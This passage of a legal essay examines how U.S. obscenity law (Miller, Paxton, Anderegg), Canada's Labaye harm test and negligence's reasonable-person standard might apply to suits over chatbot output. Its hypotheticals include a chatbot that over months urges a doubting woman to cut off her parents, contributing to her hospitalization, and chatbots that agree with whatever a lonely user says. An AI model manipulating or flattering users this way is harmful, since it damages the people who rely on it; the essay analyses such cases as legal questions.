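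Jurors may consider both sensitive adults and people whom nothing shocks, because both belong to the community. But jurors may not concentrate on the most sensitive people, which *Hicklin* allowed. A devout user who finds a chatbot's role play degrading therefore counts as one adult among many.

A work made for what the trial judge called a "deviant" sexual group might not arouse the average person, so the Court also lets jurors ask whether it appeals to the prurient interest of the people it was meant for. This makes it easier to convict someone who sells unusual material. It also lets a majority judge desires it doesn't share, because jurors still use the community's standards to decide what is patently offensive.

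Burger wrote that "average person" was no less clear than "reasonable person", which courts had used for generations. He also admitted that instructions can only tell jurors to find the community's collective view as best they can. That view is hardest to find when the community is morally divided, which is when a chatbot case would most need it. If half the adults in a county think explicit role play is harmless and half think it is wicked, almost nobody holds the average view, so the jurors will have to invent one.

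### The separate standard for minors

Obscenity law allows a separate test for material sold to children. Sam Ginsberg, a Long Island shopkeeper, sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. The magazines weren't obscene for adults, but New York banned the sale of sexual material "harmful to minors" to anyone under 17. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the law in an opinion by Brennan. Under the law's test, a court had to consider the prurient interest of minors, what adults thought suitable for them, and the material's importance to them.

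Brennan relied on the state's interest in children's welfare and on parents' authority over their upbringing. Parents who disagreed with the law could still buy the magazines for their children. He conceded that science had not shown that such material harms the young, but he required only that the legislature's belief in the harm be rational. The Court later made clear in *Brown* that violent material is not treated the same way.

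In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court considered how far a state may burden adults to enforce this standard online. Texas requires websites to check users' ages if at least a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, upheld the law, reasoning that a state that may keep such material from children may also demand proof of age, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to meet than the strict scrutiny the Court applied when it struck down California's video game law. Justice Elena Kagan argued for the three dissenters that the law directly burdens speech that adults have a right to see, so Texas should have had to show that it needed to burden adults this much.

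Lawyers disagree about how much *Paxton* changed. *Supreme Court Traps Itself in Muddy First Amendment Standards* says the ruling is probably limited to obscene content. Candeub (2026), in *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, thinks it may signal that judges are more willing to control pornography. He is general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, so his reading may influence government policy. But Thomas left the obscenity test for adults unchanged, and checking users' ages does not show that a company's output is lawful for adults.

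The one-third threshold is also hard to apply to chatbots. A regulator can count the videos on a pornography site, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed stock of content to count. An app sold mainly for explicit role play would be easier to classify.

### Brennan's objection and the reply

On the same day as *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), about two Atlanta cinemas that showed sexual films to adults only. A sign warned people who disliked nudity to stay out. Georgia wanted a court order against the films. Burger held that the audience's consent didn't give the cinemas a constitutional defence. He said a state could act to protect the quality of life and the tone of commerce, even without conclusive proof that obscene films cause harm. He denied that this was thought control, because the state was restricting a public business, not people's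 beliefs.

Brennan, who had written *Roth*, now thought the effort to define obscenity had failed. Justices Stewart and Thurgood Marshall joined his dissent. Brennan argued that words like "prurient" and "patently offensive" mean different things to different people, so sellers can't know in advance what is criminal and will stop selling lawful material to be safe. Judges also have to look at one film after another without a rule that would settle the next case. He would have let states protect children and unwilling viewers, but not punish sales to consenting adults.

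Burger answered in *Miller* that legislatures would now have to specify the forbidden conduct, which would give sellers fair notice. He also thought Brennan was inconsistent. If the definition is too vague for adults, it should also be too vague for children and passers-by, since no legislature can achieve "god-like precision" for them either. Brennan responded that a state has stronger reasons to act in those cases, which can justify some vagueness.

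Each of them was right about part of the problem. *Miller* gives reliable notice about what can't be obscene, so a company knows its chatbot's opinions on baptism are safe, but it gives poor notice about which explicit scenes go too far. Brennan's objection is stronger for chatbots than it was for films. A cinema owner could ask a lawyer to watch a film before opening night, while a chatbot company would have to judge millions of private scenes as its software writes them.

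### The bill that would drop community standards

Senator Mike Lee of Utah shares part of Brennan's complaint but draws the opposite conclusion. His office asks which community's standards could apply on the internet, and he proposes a single national definition. The U.S. Senate's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) mentions neither the average person nor community standards, and it drops patent offensiveness. An image would be obscene if it appealed to the prurient interest, showed sexual acts or lewd nudity with the "objective intent to arouse", and lacked serious value. The sponsors say in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that this would end the law's dependence on "ever-changing and elusive public opinion".

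Critics see that dependence as a protection. Jacob Mchangama and Ashkhen Kazaryan, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that community standards are a safeguard because they let local norms shape what counts as obscene. Without them, residents of a state where most adults tolerate pornography would lose that protection from federal prosecution.

The bill might treat similar cases more consistently, since it would no longer matter where the jury sat. It would still require a moral judgment. Congress would make most of that judgment once, by deciding that sexual images intended to arouse are wrong unless they have serious value, but jurors would still have to recognise a prurient appeal without being told whose sense of shame to use. Congress also can't remove First Amendment protection by statute, so the law would probably succeed only if the Supreme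 Court gave up part of *Miller*.

This is hypothetical for now. Lee introduced the bill on May 8, 2025, and LegiList's *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* shows no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day. An identical bill is in the House. Neither of Lee's earlier versions, from 2022 and 2024, got a committee hearing, and this one will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill covers only visual depictions, so it would apply to a chatbot's pictures but not its written role play.

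### A private conversation as the work

Words alone can be obscene, as the Supreme Court said in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), a case about a paperback with no pictures. So the man who regrets his explicit role play can at least argue that the transcript was obscene.

His lawyer would first have to say what "the work" is. This is usually obvious. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 Eighth Circuit case, the works were three anime drawings, each of which a juror could take in at a glance. But suppose the man talked to the chatbot every night for eight months, mostly about his divorce and the novels he was reading, and a tenth of the text was explicit. The dominant theme would be loneliness if the work is the whole transcript, but sex if it is one evening's explicit scene. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw the same difficulty with websites in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), where it was unclear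 whether to judge a single image, a page or an entire site.

The most sensible unit to judge as one work seems to be a continuous scene, from where the role play begins to where it stops. If judges treat eight months of conversation as one work, a company could protect any scene by surrounding it with small talk. The Court has already refused to let a publisher save an obscene book by printing a line of Voltaire on the flyleaf. If judges treat each reply as a work, they return to *Hicklin*, which let courts judge a book by selected passages. The company could still fairly ask the jury to read what came before the scene if the story depended on it.

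The question about value is hard too, because Burger's four kinds of value don't obviously include comfort. The conversations may have helped the man get through a terrible winter without having any literary, artistic, political or scientific value. He also wrote part of the text, so the jurors would be judging his writing along with the chatbot's.

Someone must also decide who distributed the scene. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish a person merely for having obscene material at home, and it rejected Georgia's argument that it was protecting the owner's mind. But later decisions did not recognize a right to sell or send him that material. The man may therefore keep the transcript on his laptop, even though the company may have had no right to send it.

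A chatbot company could argue that the user ordered the scene and that nobody on its staff read it. The first argument is weak, since a bookseller who fills an order is still selling a book. The second is stronger, because a prosecutor has to show that a distributor knew the nature of the material, and a company may know nothing about one conversation in millions. But the company would have trouble claiming ignorance if it advertised an explicit mode and charged for it. Section 230 wouldn't protect it from a federal prosecution, because the statute exempts federal criminal law. No appeals court appears to have decided who counts as the distributor of a chatbot's output.

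A finding of obscenity would only remove the company's First Amendment defence. The man would still have to prove a tort and an injury, and the company would point out that he asked for the scene and paid for it.

### What the Anderegg case decided

The closest appellate ruling on AI output is the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors say Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children who don't exist, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

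On August 25, 2026, the three appeals judges agreed with him. *Stanley* protects possessing obscene material at home, but the Supreme Court has made an exception for real child sexual abuse material because children suffer when it is produced and circulated. The government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no actual child, but argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, support the market for real material and make real victims harder to identify. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), so the appeals judges had to as well. They expressed misgivings because the 2002 decision came long before software could produce convincing fakes. Judge John Lee, joined by one colleague, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance.

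The other three charges remain, and a jury may have to apply *Miller* to the images. The government ordinarily had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it appears not to have done so by early December. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the ruling shows why the justices need to clarify the law for generative AI.

The prosecutors treated Anderegg, who wrote the prompts and ran the software, as the producer. That doesn't settle who the producer is when a company's servers write the scene. Oddly, under the ruling, the state can rely on the community's standards to punish someone for supplying images, but must show harm to actual people to punish him for keeping the same images at home. Even near-universal disgust can't substitute for evidence of that harm.

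### Whether the test could cover other moral harms

A legislature that wanted to copy *Miller* for religious or political harms could let people sue over a chatbot's advice if three conditions were met: the average local adult would find that the advice exploited an unhealthy impulse, such as resentment of one's parents; the advice urged, in a patently offensive way, an act that the statute lists; and a reasonable person would find no serious value in it.

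States must confine obscenity laws to works that depict or describe sexual conduct, as vLex's *Miller v. California* notes. In *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped New York from banning a film as sacrilegious, because a state has no legitimate interest in protecting religions from views their followers dislike. In *Kingsley Pictures v. Regents* (1959), New York had refused to license a film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* because it presented adultery as acceptable. The Court reversed that decision because the state was punishing the film for an idea.

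The Court kept the old restriction on obscenity but abandoned the one on blasphemy. History alone doesn't explain the difference, because censors pursued blasphemy long before obscenity, and a Massachusetts law of 1711 banned "filthy, obscene or profane" songs and mock sermons together. A better explanation is that a rule against blasphemy necessarily favors one belief over another, while a list of sexual acts can apply to sellers of any belief. This is only partly true, because jurors' views on what makes sex shameful often come from their religion.

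Even applied as written, the copied test would also fail. The legislature couldn't list "leaving a church" as a forbidden subject of advice without listing "staying in one", and if it listed both, chatbots could hardly discuss religion. Political advice has political value almost by definition, and religious advice would usually pass once the legislature added religion to the kinds of value that count. An honest jury would therefore almost always find for the company on the question of value.

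A state could still borrow just the question about value, by passing a law that a company isn't liable for offensive output in which a reasonable person would find serious value, whatever the local majority thinks. Since this would only narrow liability, it would probably raise few constitutional problems. Stevens's version would protect unpopular views better, because a company would need to show only that some reasonable people could value what its chatbot wrote.

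## Canada's change from community tolerance to proof of harm

Canadian judges started from the English *Hicklin* test and, like American judges, replaced it with a community standard. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada gave up that standard. To convict someone of indecency, a prosecutor now has to prove harm, and evidence that most people disapprove isn't enough.

### What Canadians would let other Canadians see

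In 1959 Canada's Parliament defined a publication as obscene if a dominant characteristic of it was the "undue exploitation of sex". Judges had to decide how much exploitation was undue. In *Brodie v. The Queen* (1962), which cleared *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, they began to rely on the community's standards.

In *Towne Cinema Theatres v. The Queen* (1985), a case about an Edmonton cinema that had shown a sex film called *Dracula Sucks*, Chief Justice Brian Dickson clarified that the standard was one of tolerance, not taste. The law professor Richard Moon explains that judges had to ask what Canadians would tolerate other Canadians seeing, rather than what they would tolerate seeing themselves. A woman who would never open an explicit book may not mind if her neighbour reads one, and her attitude would count in the book's favour. The standard was also national, so it was the same in small-town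 New Brunswick as in downtown Toronto, as the LGBT magazine Xtra put it.

Asking what the community would tolerate protects minority tastes better than asking what people like. But courts usually guessed the answer. Moon notes that judges could rely on their own knowledge of public attitudes instead of evidence. Few obscenity trials had juries, as Jochelson and Gacek point out in *Reconstitutions of Harm* (2019), so a single judge often decided what the community would tolerate.

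### Butler and the link between tolerance and harm

In 1982 Canada adopted the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a constitutional bill of rights that protects expression but allows reasonable limits that the government can justify. Donald Butler's case showed how that applied to obscenity.

Butler opened the Avenue Video Boutique, a hard-core video and magazine shop, in Winnipeg in August 1987. Police seized his stock twice, and he faced 250 counts. The trial judge convicted him on eight and acquitted him on the rest. Manitoba's Court of Appeal convicted him on all of them, reasoning that the films showed purely physical activity and conveyed no meaning for the Charter to protect. In *R. v. Butler and McCord* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the films did convey meaning. It upheld the obscenity law as a reasonable limit on expression, but read it more narrowly and ordered a new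 trial on every count.

Justice John Sopinka wrote for seven of the nine judges, in an opinion excerpted in York University's *Obscenity and Pornography* (2001). Earlier judges had asked separately whether the community would tolerate a work and whether it was degrading. Sopinka complained that nobody could tell whether the community had rejected a film because it degraded people or because it offended its morals. He therefore said judges should estimate what the community would let others see based on how much harm might follow. By harm he meant making people more likely to act in an anti-social way, such as men mistreating women.

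Under this test, explicit sex with violence is almost always obscene. Degrading or dehumanizing sex without violence is obscene if the risk of harm is substantial. Other explicit sex is lawful unless the producers used children to make it. Material that would otherwise be obscene is lawful if it is necessary to a serious artistic work.

Sopinka held that the state could no longer enforce sexual morality merely because it was conventional. But he allowed Parliament to act on moral views that protect the values of a free and democratic society, which he said included women's equality. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) had pressed the equality point by arguing that pornography is a form of sex discrimination, as its *R v Butler 1992* recounts. *Limiting Rights to Protect Morality* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2021) reports that the Court has not revisited the question of when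 protecting morality can justify limiting a right.

The evidence of harm was weak. Sopinka conceded that nobody could prove exactly that degrading material harms women, and relied on a "substantial body of opinion" that it does. A few years later in the *Ottawa Law Review*, Crerar called the social science frail and argued that judges were still using their intuition about an abstract community.

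The early results partly support his view. In 1993 an Ontario judge convicted Toronto's Glad Day Bookshop for selling *Bad Attitude*, a lesbian magazine with a story about bondage. Sopinka had written that apparent consent can make a scene more degrading, and the judge found that it did here. In *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000), the Supreme Court found that customs officers had discriminated against a Vancouver gay and lesbian bookshop by holding up its imports. The justices blamed the officers rather than the test, but the word "degrading" plainly gave officials considerable room to act on their own feelings about gay sex.

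### The Montreal swingers' clubs

Jean-Paul Labaye ran L'Orage, a three-storey club in Montreal where couples and single people met for group sex. Staff interviewed applicants to check that they knew what went on there, and a doorman admitted only members and their guests. Joining cost $200, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgments to Be Rendered in Appeals* (2005). The sex took place only in Labaye's apartment on the top floor, behind one door marked "Privé" and another with a keypad lock. Prosecutors charged him with keeping a bawdy-house, a term that in the Criminal Code included a place for indecent acts.

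Judges applied the tolerance test to indecent acts as well as obscene publications. The trial judge convicted Labaye, partly because she thought the sex was degrading and contemptuous of moral values, and Quebec's Court of Appeal upheld the conviction by two votes to one. On the same day, the appeal court acquitted James Kouri, whose bar was less private than Labaye's club. Kouri's bar charged couples $6 and drew a translucent curtain around the dance floor every half hour for group sex. Of the two judges who sat on both appeals, one voted to convict both men and the other voted to acquit both, so a different third judge decided each case.

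The Supreme Court of Canada decided both cases on December 21, 2005. By seven votes to two, it set aside Labaye's conviction and upheld Kouri's acquittal. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority in *R. v. Labaye*. In a passage quoted by Jochelson and Gacek, she called morals and taste "subjective, arbitrary and unworkable" in criminal law, and added that a diverse society can function only if it is generous toward minority practices. She doubted that anyone could say what "the community" would tolerate when its members disagree. In practice, she thought, the community standard had reflected the personal views of judges, jurors and expert witnesses. *Butler* had tied tolerance to harm, but McLachlin required proof of the harm itself.

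### The two steps of the harm test

The prosecutor has to prove two things beyond a reasonable doubt, as the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2005) summarizes them.

1. The conduct causes harm, or a significant risk of harm, that threatens a value which the constitution or a similar fundamental law already recognizes.
2. The harm or risk is serious enough to be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

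McLachlin recognized three kinds of harm and left room for others. Conduct can interfere with the freedom of people who don't want to see it, make others more likely to behave anti-socially, or physically or psychologically injure the people taking part.

The reference to the constitution keeps moral disapproval from counting as harm. McLachlin named autonomy, liberty, equality and human dignity among the recognized values. A judge can't add chastity to them just because most Canadians admire it, even if they sincerely believe that group sex damages the country.

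The degree of harm depends partly on the risk, so a graver harm can meet the test with a smaller chance of happening. McLachlin acknowledged that judges make value judgments at this step and asked them to state those judgments openly. She also wanted actual evidence in most cases, usually from experts, and rejected vague claims that sexual conduct would change people's attitudes and lead to crime.

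The case against Labaye failed at the first step. Nobody saw the sex unwillingly, and there was no evidence that it had produced hostility to women or that anyone had felt pressure to join in. The trial judge had relied on the risk of sexually transmitted disease. The majority excluded that risk because, although it is a physical harm, it does not bear on whether an act is indecent. The same limit would matter in a suit over a chatbot, because an injury from lost sleep is not evidence of whether the conversation was degrading.

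### The dissent's defence of a common morality

Justices Michel Bastarache and Louis LeBel called the new test "neither desirable nor workable". They argued that harm had always been only one sign of what the community would tolerate, and that the majority had made the community's social values irrelevant. In their view, a state may criminalize conduct on fundamental ethical grounds even if it harms nobody.

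Their position resembles that of the English judge Patrick Devlin, who argued in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) that a shared morality helps hold a society together and that the law may defend it. If the dispute is about whether a community may protect its morals for their own sake, someone who agrees with Devlin has good reason to feel that McLachlin assumed it may not by counting only harm to other values.

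The dissenters would have kept the tolerance test and considered eight factors: whether the place was private, who took part and watched, what warning they had, how the owner controlled access, whether it was a business, the purpose of the acts, how participants behaved, and whether anyone suffered harm. They thought a judge could apply the test objectively by setting personal convictions aside. They would have convicted both men, mainly because the public could easily enter and had to pay.

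These factors are relevant to judging a sexual business, but the dissenters didn't say how much each should weigh. A list of factors also doesn't by itself make judges agree. The dissenters considered L'Orage's interview superficial, while the majority considered its entry controls sufficient. The dissenters' approach also gave little protection to people whose morality differs from the community's, because it didn't treat the participants' consent as decisive.

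### How the moral dispute returns as a dispute about harm

Critics objected to *Labaye* for different reasons. Markovic, in *The Right to Swing?*, agreed that Labaye should go free but found the reliance on harm alone puzzling and inconsistent with earlier cases. Jochelson and Kramar, in *Governing through Precaution to Protect Equality and Freedom* (2011), objected that a test based on risk lets the state punish people without empirical evidence of harm, much as governments justify security measures by pointing to dangers that may never occur.

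The American legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had argued more generally in "The Collapse of the Harm Principle" (1999) that people restate their moral objections as claims of harm once they learn that courts listen only to such claims. Opponents of pornography who used to call it sinful started to argue that it damages neighbourhoods or women, and their critics pointed to the harm of censorship. A judge needs something beyond the idea of harm to compare the two.

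McLachlin's requirement of a recognized value partly meets Harcourt's objection, because it excludes some harms before anyone weighs them. But "dignity" is so broad that a devout Catholic and a sex worker can each sincerely invoke it against the other.

Judges in later cases seem to have asked for less proof than McLachlin wanted. Jochelson and Gacek studied 48 cases that used *Labaye* and found that judges often filled gaps in the evidence with inference, or said a harm was too obvious to need expert evidence. Judges had also applied the test in cases on political speech, administrative law and sentencing. Jochelson and Gacek conclude that judges' tastes still influence the results, although they found that most judges treated the test as a nuanced framework.

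The Supreme Court of Canada has not entirely stopped referring to a community standard of tolerance. In 2009 it held that Vancouver's transit authorities couldn't refuse political advertisements on buses. Justice Marie Deschamps cited *Labaye*, but wrote that such a standard might still justify limits on offensive advertisements. In 2019 Parliament repealed the bawdy-house offence for which Labaye had been prosecuted.

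### Two chatbot outputs under the harm test

The *Labaye* test is part of criminal law, so a Canadian judge wouldn't apply it directly to a user's private suit against a chatbot company. The Charter doesn't directly govern such suits either, although judges develop the common law in line with its values. The test's two steps are still useful for examining a claim.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a comic sex story about a priest and a nun, and enjoys the result. A newspaper later describes the story, and a poll finds that 70 percent of the country thinks no company should sell such things. The claim fails at the first step because nobody read the story unwillingly, there is no evidence that it will lead anyone to mistreat others, and the man was not harmed. It would still fail if the poll had found 95 percent. Under the dissenters' test, the poll would matter a great deal, and a judge would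 have to weigh it and the commercial sale against the privacy of the conversation. The result might change if the chatbot had sent the story to someone who had asked for a recipe, because that person did not choose to see it.

Suppose a chatbot spends five months telling a woman with religious doubts that her parents' faith has made her ill and that she should stop speaking to them. She cuts off contact, becomes severely depressed and spends three weeks in hospital. A psychiatrist testifies that the conversations contributed to her illness. Psychological injury is a recognized kind of harm, and she could link it to her autonomy if the chatbot had manipulated her. Her loss of faith wouldn't count as harm, because the constitution recognizes her freedom to believe or stop believing, but not the truth of either position. A woman who became depressed after a chatbot pressed her to stay in the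 church could bring the same claim with the same chance of success.

The second step is a poor fit for her lawsuit because one person's depression, however severe, is unlikely to be incompatible with the functioning of society. The same pattern in thousands of users might be, if company records showed it. Private law exists to compensate individuals, so a civil court would instead have to ask whether her own injury was serious.

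Proof of injury also doesn't show that the company did wrong. People who leave a close religious community often suffer, even when they are glad years later that they left. If the chatbot had answered her questions honestly and kindly and she had become just as depressed, the psychiatrist might give the same evidence. The jurors would then have to decide whether the advice was good, which is the moral question the test was supposed to avoid.

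The man who regrets his explicit role play may have a diagnosable illness because he believes he sinned, while a secular user would have been untroubled. Counting his suffering as harm would let people with strict consciences turn their moral objections into injuries, which other people couldn't do. But if the court disregards his suffering, it treats his illness as less real than other people's because of his religion. McLachlin didn't have to resolve this in *Labaye* because none of the participants had complained.

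### What an American court could borrow

*With U.S. Lawrence logic, high court says morality can play no role*, in Gay City News, compared *Labaye* to *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). In *Lawrence* the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on gay sex, holding that a majority's moral disapproval couldn't justify it. But *Lawrence* concerned private conduct, and the Court didn't extend it to the sale of obscene material. Under *Paris Adult Theatre* an American state still doesn't need conclusive proof of harm to restrict such sales, and a trial judge has to apply all three parts of *Miller*.

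American judges also couldn't use *Butler*'s idea of harm to punish more speech. Indianapolis tried something similar with an ordinance that let people sue over pornography, defined as the sexually explicit subordination of women. A federal appeals court struck it down in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985). Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that such images help to keep women subordinate, but he thought this only showed their power as speech. He considered the ordinance viewpoint discrimination because it punished one view of women and permitted another. The Canadian justices saw their law as protecting equality, but Easterbrook's view prevails in the United States.

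Two of McLachlin's three kinds of harm would run into similar trouble. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state generally can't punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, so a general tendency to encourage anti-social behaviour isn't enough. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court expected people in a courthouse corridor to look away from a jacket with an obscenity on it, and a chatbot user can close the window even more easily.

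The idea of injury to the user is easier to borrow, as long as a court uses it only to narrow liability. State judges make most tort law, so a state supreme court could hold that moral offence alone is never a compensable injury and require a plaintiff to connect her claim to an interest that a constitution or statute already protects. Statutes would be a less stable guide than the Canadian Charter because an ordinary majority can rewrite them. States can also protect sexual expression more than *Miller* does. Oregon's supreme court held in *State v. Henry* (1987) that the state's constitution protects the sale of obscene material to consenting adults.

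A judge who adopted this rule could apply it before trial. In the suit by the woman who left her church, the judge could let her claim for depression and hospital bills proceed but strike out her claim for lost faith, so that jurors would not set damages for it.

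## The reasonable person in negligence claims

The woman who cut off her parents after five months of a chatbot's advice would probably sue for negligence. Her depression is an undisputed harm, but jurors would still have to decide whether the company had been careless. They would compare its conduct with that of a reasonable person, an imagined careful member of society, and American law gives them little guidance beyond that phrase.

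### What she would have to prove

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, says that a negligence plaintiff has to show an injury, a duty that the defendant owed her, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. That link can't be too remote.

Judges decide whether a duty exists. People generally owe each other reasonable care to avoid physical injury and damage to property. Courts are much more reluctant to award damages for emotional harm caused by carelessness, and many allow it only in special situations, such as when the plaintiff was in physical danger. A woman whose only complaint was her lost faith would therefore usually lose before any jury considered the company's conduct. She would have a better chance if her claim also included three weeks in hospital, though not in every state. The reasonable person therefore matters mostly in mixed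 claims of this kind.

The jury normally decides whether a defendant breached the duty of care. A defendant did so if he was less careful than a reasonable person would have been in his situation, even if he meant well. Jurors compare a seven-year-old with other children of that age, a blind person with a reasonable blind person, and a doctor with a reasonable doctor, but they make no allowance for poor judgment. Jaeger cites a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the ordinary standard to a teenage girl who functioned at the level of a preschooler.

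### A haystack and a car door

In 1835 an English farmer named Menlove stacked damp hay at the edge of his land, near two cottages owned by Vaughan. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. Menlove was insured, and he said "he would chance it". He later made a chimney through the stack, which may have made things worse. The hay ignited, and the fire spread to his own barn and then to the cottages, which burned down.

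In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), Menlove's lawyer argued that a man who had honestly used his best judgment shouldn't have to pay for lacking "the highest order of intelligence", and that nobody could say what ordinary prudence was. The judges rejected both arguments. Chief Justice Nicholas Tindal thought that liability based on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said jurors had always managed to apply the standard of a prudent man.

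Lawyers often call this the origin of the reasonable person, although the judges never used that phrase and the historian Simon Stern traces the idea to a 1703 criminal case. Tindal could rely on jurors partly because nobody in the courtroom doubted that a burnt cottage was a loss.

American judges tried to explain where the standard comes from. Quimbee's *Osborne v. Montgomery*, a summary for law students, recounts that in 1928 Dudley Montgomery opened his car door in front of Lester Osborne, a 13-year-old cyclist. The jury found for the boy. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931), Chief Justice Marvin Rosenberry approved an instruction that defined ordinary care as the care that "the great mass of mankind" takes in similar circumstances. He admitted that this was indefinite but said he knew of nothing better.

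Rosenberry also described negligence as a balancing of social interests. A careful driver can splash a bystander with dirty water on a rainy day without having to pay, because the benefit of letting people travel far outweighs the harm. The Wisconsin Supreme Court treated this balancing as the same idea as the habits of the great mass, and the two rarely conflict on the road. They can easily conflict when a chatbot discusses religion, because a majority's habits may serve only the majority's interests.

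The Osborne jurors also had to judge whether the boy had been careless by the standard of other boys of his age and experience. A chatbot company would similarly argue that the woman was careless to let a machine decide whether she spoke to her parents. Jurors will probably find her trust in the advice more reasonable if they think it was sound than if they think it was wicked.

### Why an industry can't set its own standard

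A company can defend itself by showing that its competitors do the same thing. The leading case on this defence concerns two tugs without working radios. In March 1928 the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when they met a gale, and two barges sank off New Jersey. The government had broadcast weather reports that would have led a prudent master to take shelter, and four other tows had already done so that day. The masters of the two tugs didn't hear the reports because their own radios, the only ones on board, didn't work.

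In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking radios, although only one towing line supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must have the last word. His remark went further than the case required, since he also found that the industry had no settled custom about radios. It has still become the general rule that following custom is evidence of care but doesn't prove that the defendant was careful.

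The rule is useful against chatbot makers because a few companies could easily settle on the same bad practice. If all of them sell chatbots that agree for months with whatever a lonely user says, none is excused because the others do the same.

Hand could call the towing industry slow because he knew it should be adopting radios, which protect a barge whatever its owner's religion. If every company trains its chatbot to avoid telling people whether to stay in their churches, a judge can't call the industry slow without an opinion about what its chatbots should do. Custom may be better evidence in such a dispute than it was for the tugs, since it shows what customers of many faiths will put up with. But it may also show only what the companies' own staff believe.

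### What people do, what they approve of, or what is right

Lawyers have never agreed on whether the reasonable person is a real type or an ideal, and there are at least three readings.

Some describe the reasonable person by what people actually do, which lets defendants see what the law expects by looking at others. But ordinary people do careless things. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives the example of texting while driving. Jaeger therefore distinguishes an average standard from an "aspirational" one, which he sets at roughly the ninetieth percentile of care. If a quarter of pedestrians would have noticed a banana peel on a crowded pavement, someone who slipped on it was careful enough by the average standard but careless by the aspirational one.

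Others look to what the community thinks people should do. Most drivers may speed on an empty road and still believe that they shouldn't.

On the third reading, the reasonable person follows a principle of justice or welfare, regardless of what people actually do or think. The principle could be to take every precaution whose benefits outweigh its burdens, or to respect everyone's freedom equally. Miller and Perry (2012), in *The Reasonable Person*, argue that only definitions of this sort are logically acceptable, and that their practical problems can be partly overcome. Jaeger quotes them as saying that it is "impossible", not merely difficult, for a juror to learn what the reasonable person is like from knowing a society. Miller and Perry don't say which principle to choose. The British judge Lord Reed has taken a similar view of evidence. English lawyers call the reasonable person "the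 man on the Clapham omnibus", after a London bus, and Reed wrote in 2014 that testimony from the bus's real passengers would be irrelevant.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested what "reasonable" means to people who might sit on juries. In his first online experiment, 48 people gave a reasonable number for each of 20 things, such as the calories a person eats in a day. Other people had estimated the average and ideal numbers for an earlier study. The mean reasonable number fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 things. In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were jurors, and the mean fell between the average and the ideal for 18 of the 20.

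The third experiment had 217 participants and 13 questions closer to real lawsuits. Separate groups estimated the average, ideal, reasonable and legally reasonable amounts. Both kinds of reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 11 of the 13 questions. For example, people thought that defendants wait 17 weeks on average for a criminal trial, that seven would be ideal, and that ten is legally reasonable. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly moral. The evidence for this is weaker in the group that got no legal background, because the ideal amounts alone predicted its answers almost as well as a blend of the average and ideal amounts did.

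In Jaeger's four experiments on careless conduct, what other people do consistently influenced participants' judgments, but whether a precaution was worth its cost never did. Together the two studies suggest that jurors start from common behaviour and adjust it toward what they think is right. Tobia treats this as one reason for the law to do the same. Miller and Perry could reply that a common habit of thought may still be a mistake. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which considers whether AI models can reproduce these human judgments, also points out that counting alone can't settle what reasonable care is.

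### How each reading handles a divided public

Suppose 55 percent of a county would never advise a doubting friend to leave her church, and 45 percent would. If the reasonable person does what most people do, the chatbot's advice to leave was careless, but it would no longer be careless if six percent of the county changed their minds. Jaeger's aspirational version of the reasonable person doesn't solve this problem, because jurors would first have to agree on who the most careful people are. A devout juror will think of people who protect a friend's faith, while a secular juror will think of people who warn a friend about a controlling family.

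The second reading produces much the same result by relying on opinion. *The Criminal Jury, Moral Judgments, and Political Representation* describes a juror with a minority view of corporal punishment who has to decide whether a parent's belief was reasonable. She must choose between voting as her community would and voting as she thinks right. A juror in the churchgoer's case would have the same problem. Minority views drop out of the jury room if everyone follows the community, but letting each juror follow her own conscience makes the verdict depend on who happened to be called for service.

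Principles of justice protect unpopular views better, since under most of them a majority's disapproval isn't a reason for liability. But different principles can lead to different results. A principle of equal freedom would treat the woman told to leave and the woman told to stay alike, while one that gives special weight to family ties might not. A jury told only to consider a "reasonable person" has no way to know which principle to apply.

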